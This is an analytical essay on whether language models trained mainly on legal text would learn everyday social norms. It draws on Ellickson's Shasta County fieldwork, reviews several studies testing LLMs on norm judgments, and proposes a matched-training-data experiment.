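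If the pattern is general, a model that learned about human behavior from the parties in lawsuits would learn partly from the people who fitted in least. The bias would be weaker in areas such as divorce, where a large share of ordinary people go to court.

### Dead letters, gossip and getting even

A statute that prohibits something doesn't show how many people obey it. One section of California's agricultural code forbade anyone in charge of a bull to let it run at large. Another required cattlemen who ran their herds on open range to include a purebred bull for every 30 cows. One county's animal control officer gave priority to the second section, which a model would have had trouble learning from the code. Officials could also impound cattle that ran loose in closed range. According to the animal control office's reports for 1980 to 1982, it impounded only one animal, which was found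 within a block of the shelter.

A model trained mainly on legal text would expect too much obedience and too much punishment. If a city requires leashes, the model might call people bad neighbors for letting their dogs run loose in an empty park at six in the morning, though the other regulars do the same. It could also expect too little of people. For example, cattlemen in Shasta County normally used at least four strands of barbed wire, though a lawful fence needed only three.

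The model would know even less about how neighbors enforce norms among themselves. When gossip works, the offender apologizes and nobody files a lawsuit. Gossip reaches the courts mainly when someone sues over a damaging lie, so legal text would show it as a wrong and seldom as a useful way to deal with a rude neighbor. The model's picture of forgiveness would have a similar problem, because courts tend to discuss it when deciding whether someone who tolerated a wrong has given up a right.

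Ellickson's informants thought retaliation should be just enough to "get even". Retaliation is often illegal, so people hide it. A local judge told Ellickson that a vicious animal was likely to "disappear" if its owner did not control it. Another resident said that some people had been stealing Frank Ellis's loose cattle.

An AI system shouldn't recommend stealing cattle, but knowing that neighbors do it can be useful. If Ellis had asked a law-trained model about his cattle straying by accident onto unfenced land in open range, it would have correctly answered that he owed nothing. A better adviser would have added that his neighbors were likely to steal some of the cattle.

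### A goat in the tomatoes

Suppose you live in open range in Shasta County in 1982, and your neighbor's goat gets into your garden and eats six tomato plants worth $8 each. The table compares what you could learn from the legal text with what Ellickson's informants would probably have told you. The only thing they said about tomatoes was that the goat's owner should help replant them. The rest of the last column comes from what they said about cattle.

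| | Legal text | Ellickson's informants |
|---|---|---|
| What you do first | Record the damage and work out its value | Telephone the owner and help catch the goat |
| What the owner owes you | $48, whether or not you had a fence | A quick visit, an apology and help with replanting |
| What you do if the owner ignores you | Send a written demand, then go to small claims court | Remember it, and tell other people |
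| What you do if the goat keeps coming back | Sue again, ask a court to order the owner to stop, or seize the goat and bill the owner for its care | Warn the owner that the goat may get hurt |

The legal answer is correct. Few residents knew that goats were an exception to the open-range rule, so a model trained on California's statutes and cases could have explained the law better than almost anyone in town.

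The model would still have given you bad advice. If you sent your neighbor a demand for $48, you would probably get some or all of the money, but you would also get a reputation for being difficult. The next time your water line broke, your neighbor might not come over to help. If you called instead, you would probably get new tomato plants, and your neighbor would feel slightly in your debt.

The neighbors' answer doesn't fit every case either. Insurance adjusters told Ellickson they received fewer than ten claims a year from the county for damage by trespassing animals. In a typical claim, a ranchette owner's horse had trampled a homeowner's shrubs. Two newcomers might therefore both expect the animal's owner to pay, and neither would think that cold. The law is also the better guide to the last row, because carrying out the threat against the goat would be a crime.

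The answer you got would depend on how developers had used the legal text. A model trained from the start on law could probably give you only the middle column. A large general model with further training on law could give you both answers, but might begin with the $48. A model that lawyers had rewarded for stating people's legal rights might leave out the telephone call unless you asked what a good neighbor would do. A model trained only to avoid illegal advice would probably tell you to call first, and would refuse to help you threaten the goat.

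### What a model could learn from the facts of cases

Legal text says much more about ordinary life than the legal rules alone do, because judges recite the facts of each case in their opinions, and witnesses and legislators often go into more detail. Henderson and colleagues note that judges in discrimination cases commonly quote the offensive words used at work. Their collection also includes court filings and records of legislative debates. A model trained on all of this would learn a good deal about how people talk and what their colleagues tolerate.

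A large amount of text makes complete gaps less likely. One source that Min and colleagues used has more than 6.5 million American court decisions. If only one decision in 100,000 mentioned that someone had offered to replant a neighbor's garden, the training data would still include about 65 examples. The zero in the reweighting table would then be a very small number, which weighting could increase. However, most of these offers would probably have failed, since the neighbors ended up in court.

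A model will probably learn most about norms from areas of law where ordinary people often end up in court and judges have to look closely at their daily lives. Custody decisions can describe who makes breakfast, who takes the children to school and what each parent thinks the other should be doing. Employment cases describe jokes, lunches and complaints to managers. Opinions and filings are probably also fairly good evidence of what people try before they sue, since lawyers like to show that their clients acted reasonably and called the other side several times first.

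The undisputed facts in a court opinion may be the most reliable. For example, an opinion about a property line might mention that the two families had shared a well for twenty years and taken turns paying for the pump. The judge would include this only to explain how the quarrel began, and neither family would have a reason to lie about it. A model that read many such passages could learn that neighbors share costs and keep rough accounts. It would have more trouble learning how large an imbalance neighbors overlook, because the opinions would mostly describe people who had stopped overlooking it.

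Some of Shasta County's norms came up in an official hearing. When the Board of Supervisors considered closing the range at Oak Run, the president of the cattlemen's association said that Ellis did not seem to care what other ranchers thought of him because, after about a decade, he "hasn't been [in the County] all that long". A reader of the transcript could infer that a rancher's reputation mattered there and that newcomers were harder to control. But the hearing took place only because the usual methods had failed with Ellis.

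## What tests of language models show

Many researchers have tested language models on social norms, but nearly all of those models were trained on huge amounts of ordinary writing. These tests can show that general text conveys a lot about norms, but they provide much less evidence about what a model would learn from legal text alone.

### Sessions as experimental subjects

American jurors rarely explain what they think a reasonable person would have done, so court opinions leave out much of what "reasonable care" means in practice. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether language models could supply this missing meaning. He repeated three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contract terms, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models were GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2,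 Qwen 3 Max and Mistral Medium, though he used only seven of them in the negligence study.

Asking a model directly what is reasonable would prove little, because it might repeat a textbook answer. Showing it two versions of a story side by side might also reveal that the questioner expected different answers. To avoid the second problem, Arbel started a new session for each judgment, with one version of the story and no memory of other sessions. He treated each session as a separate subject, as in a drug trial, and compared the average answers to each version. In about half of the sessions, he also told the model to play an ordinary person, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education.

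A thousand sessions with one model are like a thousand interviews with one person who forgets each interview, rather than interviews with a thousand people. They give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but Arbel had only eight models from which to generalize.

### Common precautions and cheap ones

In the negligence study, the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger had 99 people read stories about accidents in which someone had skipped a precaution. The stories varied in whether 90 percent or only 10 percent of people took the precaution, and in whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking.

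Law textbooks emphasize cost. Under a well-known formula from Judge Learned Hand, skipping a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss

A $50 precaution against a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss passes this test, because the expected loss is $100. But what other people did affected the judgments of both Jaeger's participants and the models much more than whether a precaution passed the test. The table shows how much each change raised the average rating on a 21-point negligence scale.

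| Change in the story | People | Models playing a person | Models with no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people take the precaution | 4.98 | 9.71 | 8.50 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 | 6.75 |

When the models played a person, only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to cost. Arbel argues that a model reciting legal doctrine would have put cost first, so the models must have learned the lay pattern from the way people ordinarily discuss carelessness. This is plausible, and it suggests that much of what models learn about lay norms comes from non-legal text. But Arbel did not vary the training data, and court opinions also discuss common practice, as in the case of the tugs without radios. The training data may also have included Jaeger's 2021 article. Using separate sessions doesn't prevent a model from reproducing a published result, and Arbel accepts that he can't rule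 out such leaks.

When playing a person, the models reacted almost twice as strongly as people did to common practice and about four times as strongly to cost. Arbel suggests that they may have learned from legal sources that cost should matter. Alternatively, people may care about cost a little more than Jaeger's study could detect, because the study was small and the effect he measured was not statistically significant.

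The sessions without a role fit the first explanation. Cost mattered more in them and common practice mattered less, so the models' judgments were closer to the textbook. The models seem to have learned both ways of judging, and the instructions affected which one they used. People who ask an assistant for advice usually don't assign it a role, so these sessions are closer to ordinary use.

### Lies and hidden fees

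Arbel's other two replications are weaker evidence about where the models learned their norms. In a study by Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points. The clerk lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer than the lie about the item (an average rating of 6.31 out of 7, against 5.46). Yet they also thought he had consented more when the lie was about points (4.72, against 3.68).

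Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of this pattern. But their ratings of consent were much lower than people's in both cases, and the difference between the two cases was only 0.35, about a third of the difference for people. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models less likely to say that someone who was deceived had consented.

Arbel treats the human pattern as contrary to legal doctrine, under which a lie about something important generally undermines consent, but some legal texts make the same distinction as Sommers's participants. Under an influential summary of American injury law, which Arbel cites, consent is ineffective when the lie concerns the essential character of what the person agreed to. A model could therefore have learned at least part of the pattern from legal texts.

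The last study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, concerned a $2.99 fee that appeared only in the fine print, after a customer had been promised that there would be no fees. Both laypeople and people with legal training had rated how far the customer consented, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Arbel could therefore measure which group each model was closer to:

distance = √(consent gap² + fairness gap² + enforcement gap²)

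Five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople. If each model had been equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would have been closer to the laypeople 36 percent of the time, so this result shows very little. All eight models rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest, but so did both groups of people.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at judging how much it matters. That may be enough to help a lawyer choose which argument to emphasize, but not to tell a rancher how many trampled tomato plants a neighbor will overlook.

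### Ordinary behavior in one country

Early tests often combined laws with informal norms. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) used 12,383 multiple-choice questions from school exercises, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 89.4 percent right. In one question, the model had to pick the law from four rules. The correct answer was stopping at a red light, and the wrong ones included cleaning the dishes. But about four-fifths of the questions came from language lessons, on skills such as telling facts from opinions, so a high score is weak evidence that a model knows how neighbors behave.

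Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) test everyday manners more directly in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 cases from 0, extremely inappropriate, to 9, extremely appropriate. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for each case.

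GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 people did. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of them, GPT-5 beat 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96 percent.

The comparison favors the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own ratings. Suppose three people rate singing in a park at 2, 5 and 8. A model that predicts the average, 5, is exactly right, while the people's ratings miss it by 2 points on average, although none of them was trying to predict it. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but a fairer comparison would pay people to predict each other's answers, as Lane and colleagues did in their experiments on legal limits.

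The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church. People rated it 6.43, perhaps because they pictured a Bible or a hymnal. For waving to a friend in your own room, the model predicted 3.02 and people gave 7.72. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking several would not fully correct the errors.

This study is better evidence than Arbel's that models learn norms from non-legal text. Models could have learned about negligence from either law or ordinary conversation, but hardly any statute or court opinion indicates whether people mind someone chewing gum on a date. The models almost certainly learned that from other writing or from people's feedback during later training.

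### Differences between countries

A model can know American manners well without knowing how manners differ elsewhere. In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each case in the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which covers 150 cases in 90 societies. They then compared the estimates with the study's ratings.

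They checked separately how large the differences between societies were in the models' predictions, and whether the models correctly identified which societies were stricter. Suppose people in three countries rate crying on a bus at −1, 0 and 1, and a model predicts −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The model puts the countries in the right order but predicts differences less than half their actual size. A model that predicted 1, 0 and −1 would get the size of the differences right but reverse the order of the countries.

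The models did badly on both measures. Their estimates varied only 43 to 49 percent as much between societies as the real ratings did. For the average case, the correlation between a model's estimates and the ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on both measures than the older GPT-5.

Asking the models in the local language helped a little, but none of them picked up the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to the ones they gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest.

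Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the information or failed to use it. If they lacked it, national laws would have one advantage as a source, since a statute clearly belongs to a particular country, while a forum post often doesn't. But laws would probably help least with the behaviors the models found hardest to predict. The models were best at predicting differences between countries over kissing and flirting, which some countries regulate, and much worse on talking and reading a newspaper, which legislatures seldom regulate.

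### What happens after someone breaks a norm

Ellickson's ranchers knew how a good neighbor behaved and whether to forgive, gossip or complain when someone behaved badly. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know how people react to norm violations. They took 450 violations from the collection by Forbes and colleagues, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear, and asked 871 people how three groups would and should respond: the violator's family and close friends, coworkers and acquaintances, and strangers.

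People expected close friends and relatives to do nothing in about 22 percent of cases, coworkers and acquaintances in 38 percent, and strangers in 60 percent. They expected direct confrontation mostly from the people closest to the violator.

Rai and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open models. All six predicted too much punishment. The open models overestimated coworkers' and acquaintances' gossip by as much as 66 percent. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude more often expected strangers to do nothing, but on average the models were least accurate about strangers. When Rai and colleagues asked what people should do, the models often switched from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

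The participants were guessing too, and people often overestimate how harshly others will react. If these participants did, the models' guesses were even further from how people actually react. Rai and colleagues suggest that outrage may be overrepresented in the models' training data, or that later training may reward them for condemning bad behavior, but they tested neither explanation.

The result makes it harder to test a prediction that law-trained models would expect too much punishment, because general models already do. Finding the same error in a law-trained model would prove little unless a comparable general model made it less often.

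### Advice in a model's own words

Ratings and multiple-choice questions are unlike most conversations with an assistant. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, May 2026) reported a test based on 3,023 dilemmas from a popular Danish radio program. Listeners send in their problems, and a panel, usually of three guests, discusses what they should do. For example, one woman had discovered that her boyfriend was still seeing his former girlfriend, which he told her only when she asked.

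The researchers gave each dilemma to several models, which answered freely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then extracted the separate suggestions from each answer, and Google's Gemma 3 27B matched them with the panel's. Gemma was also one of the models in the test, so the matching may have favored its own advice. The final score is the average of two numbers:

- shared advice = matching suggestions on which both agree ÷ all suggestions from both
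- agreement on matches = matching suggestions on which both agree ÷ all matching suggestions

Suppose the panel discusses eight suggestions and a model discusses ten. Five match, and the panel and the model agree on whether four of these are good ideas but disagree on the fifth. The two numbers are 4 ÷ 18 = 0.22 and 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, and the score is their average, 0.51.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.484 for Odin Large, from a Danish company, to 0.568 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-5 scored 0.521. These scores are better than they look, because even a model that gave exactly the same eight suggestions as the panel, with each matching only one other, would get 8 ÷ 16 for its first number and score 0.75. Long answers also lower the score by adding suggestions the panel didn't make, which may partly explain why Mistral Small, with its shorter answers, beat larger models.

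The models agreed with the panel more than usual about nuisance neighbors and shared living. This is encouraging for people who want advice about neighbors, but the panelists were often celebrities on an entertainment program. Kostiuk and colleagues also did not check their final scores against people's judgments of how closely two pieces of advice agreed.

### Models that have read mostly law

Researchers usually build legal language models to do legal work. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models for artificial intelligence* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023) surveys models for tasks such as finding relevant cases, classifying documents and predicting judgments. A brief search found no published test of everyday social norms on a model trained only or mainly on legal text, though one may exist. Some models come close enough to show what such a test would have to control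 for.

The small Indian model in *PARAMANU-AYN* learned from Supreme Court cases, the constitution and the penal code. The paper evaluates a 97-million-parameter version on several general tests without training it for them.

| Test | Score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest ending to an everyday scene (HellaSwag) | 27.2% | 25% |
| Choose the better way to do a practical task (PIQA) | 52.2% | 50% |
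| Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event (COPA) | 54.0% | 50% |
| Predict whether an appeal succeeds | 52.0% | 50% |

The model's small size could explain all four results, so the first three scores are only weak evidence that legal text teaches very little common sense. The model was hardly better at predicting appeals, which is a legal task, and its developers did not report how a general model of the same size would have done.

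Min and colleagues compared models of similar size, mainly on how well they predicted text. They also ran classification tasks on a model whose training text was 59 percent computer code and 27 percent law. It correctly labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative 57 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Pythia, the general model. When it could consult a store of relevant text, it reached 74 percent. A model that struggles to tell whether a reviewer liked a film would probably also struggle to tell whether a neighbor is annoyed, but the code in its training text may have contributed to the low score as much as the law did.

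According to the *Lawyer LLaMA Technical Report* (2023), further training on Chinese legal text slightly improved the average score of a model first trained on general text. The average covered four tests of general ability, none of which was about manners.

*The KL3M Data Project* (2025) offers training text chosen to avoid copyright problems, including court and government documents. The KL3M models, trained on text of this kind, would be good candidates for a test of everyday norms, but a low score would be hard to interpret without a matching model trained on general text.

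### An experiment with matched training text

To find out what models learn about norms from legal text, researchers would need to train several models that differ only in their training text. Min and colleagues' collection contains about 27 billion tokens of public domain legal text. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, so that is enough to train a model with about 1.3 billion parameters.

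One model would train on all 27 billion tokens of legal text. A second would train on 27 billion tokens of general text, with legal documents removed. Those documents make up about 9 percent of the general collection used for Pythia. A third would train on half of each. Because this mixed model would train on only half as much general text as the second model, the researchers should also train a model on that half alone. The scores below are invented correlations between each model's predictions and people's ratings of everyday behavior.

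| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| 27 billion tokens of law | 0.15 |
| 13.5 billion general | 0.50 |
| 13.5 billion general and 13.5 billion law | 0.54 |
| 27 billion general | 0.60 |

With these results, adding law to the smaller general collection would have raised the score by 0.04, while adding the same amount of general text would have raised it by 0.10. Legal text would have taught the model something about norms, but less than half as much as general text.

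The models should have the same design and divide words into tokens in the same way. The researchers should train each one three times from different random starting points, in case one run is unusually good or bad. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so at the efficiency reported in *PARAMANU-AYN*, one full run would take about 450 hours on a single A100 chip. All twelve runs would take fewer than 5,000 hours, which many university laboratories could afford.

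The cases by Strimling and colleagues would suit a test of everyday norms, since both the raters and most of the legal text are American. Researchers should write each case once in plain English and once in the style of a court opinion. If the legal model did well only on the court-opinion version, its errors on the plain version would come more from unfamiliar wording than from ignorance of norms.

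Cases where law and norms conflict need a separate test. For each case, the test would ask the model what the law requires, what most people do, and what others would think of someone who insisted on the legal rule. The cases could include a cow on open range or a cancelled order for widgets, but new cases from local residents would be better, because a model may have been trained on Ellickson or Macaulay. The test should include as many cases where law and norms agree. Otherwise a model could score well by always choosing the opposite of the legal answer.

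If the legal model answered the questions about norms nearly as well as the general model, the facts in court opinions would be a much richer source of norms than the fieldwork suggests, and Nay's proposal would be stronger. If the legal model answered questions about the law correctly but gave the legal rule when asked what neighbors expect, the critics would have direct evidence of the error they predict. All the models might also do little better than chance because they were too small. The experiment would then be inconclusive and would need to be repeated with larger models and more legal text.

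A second experiment would be closer to what developers do now. Researchers would further train three copies of one large general model, one on legal text, one on general text and one on a mix, using the same amount of text for each. They would then ask each copy what the neighbors expect and what it would advise, to find out whether legal training had made the model less able to identify norms or only less likely to recommend them.
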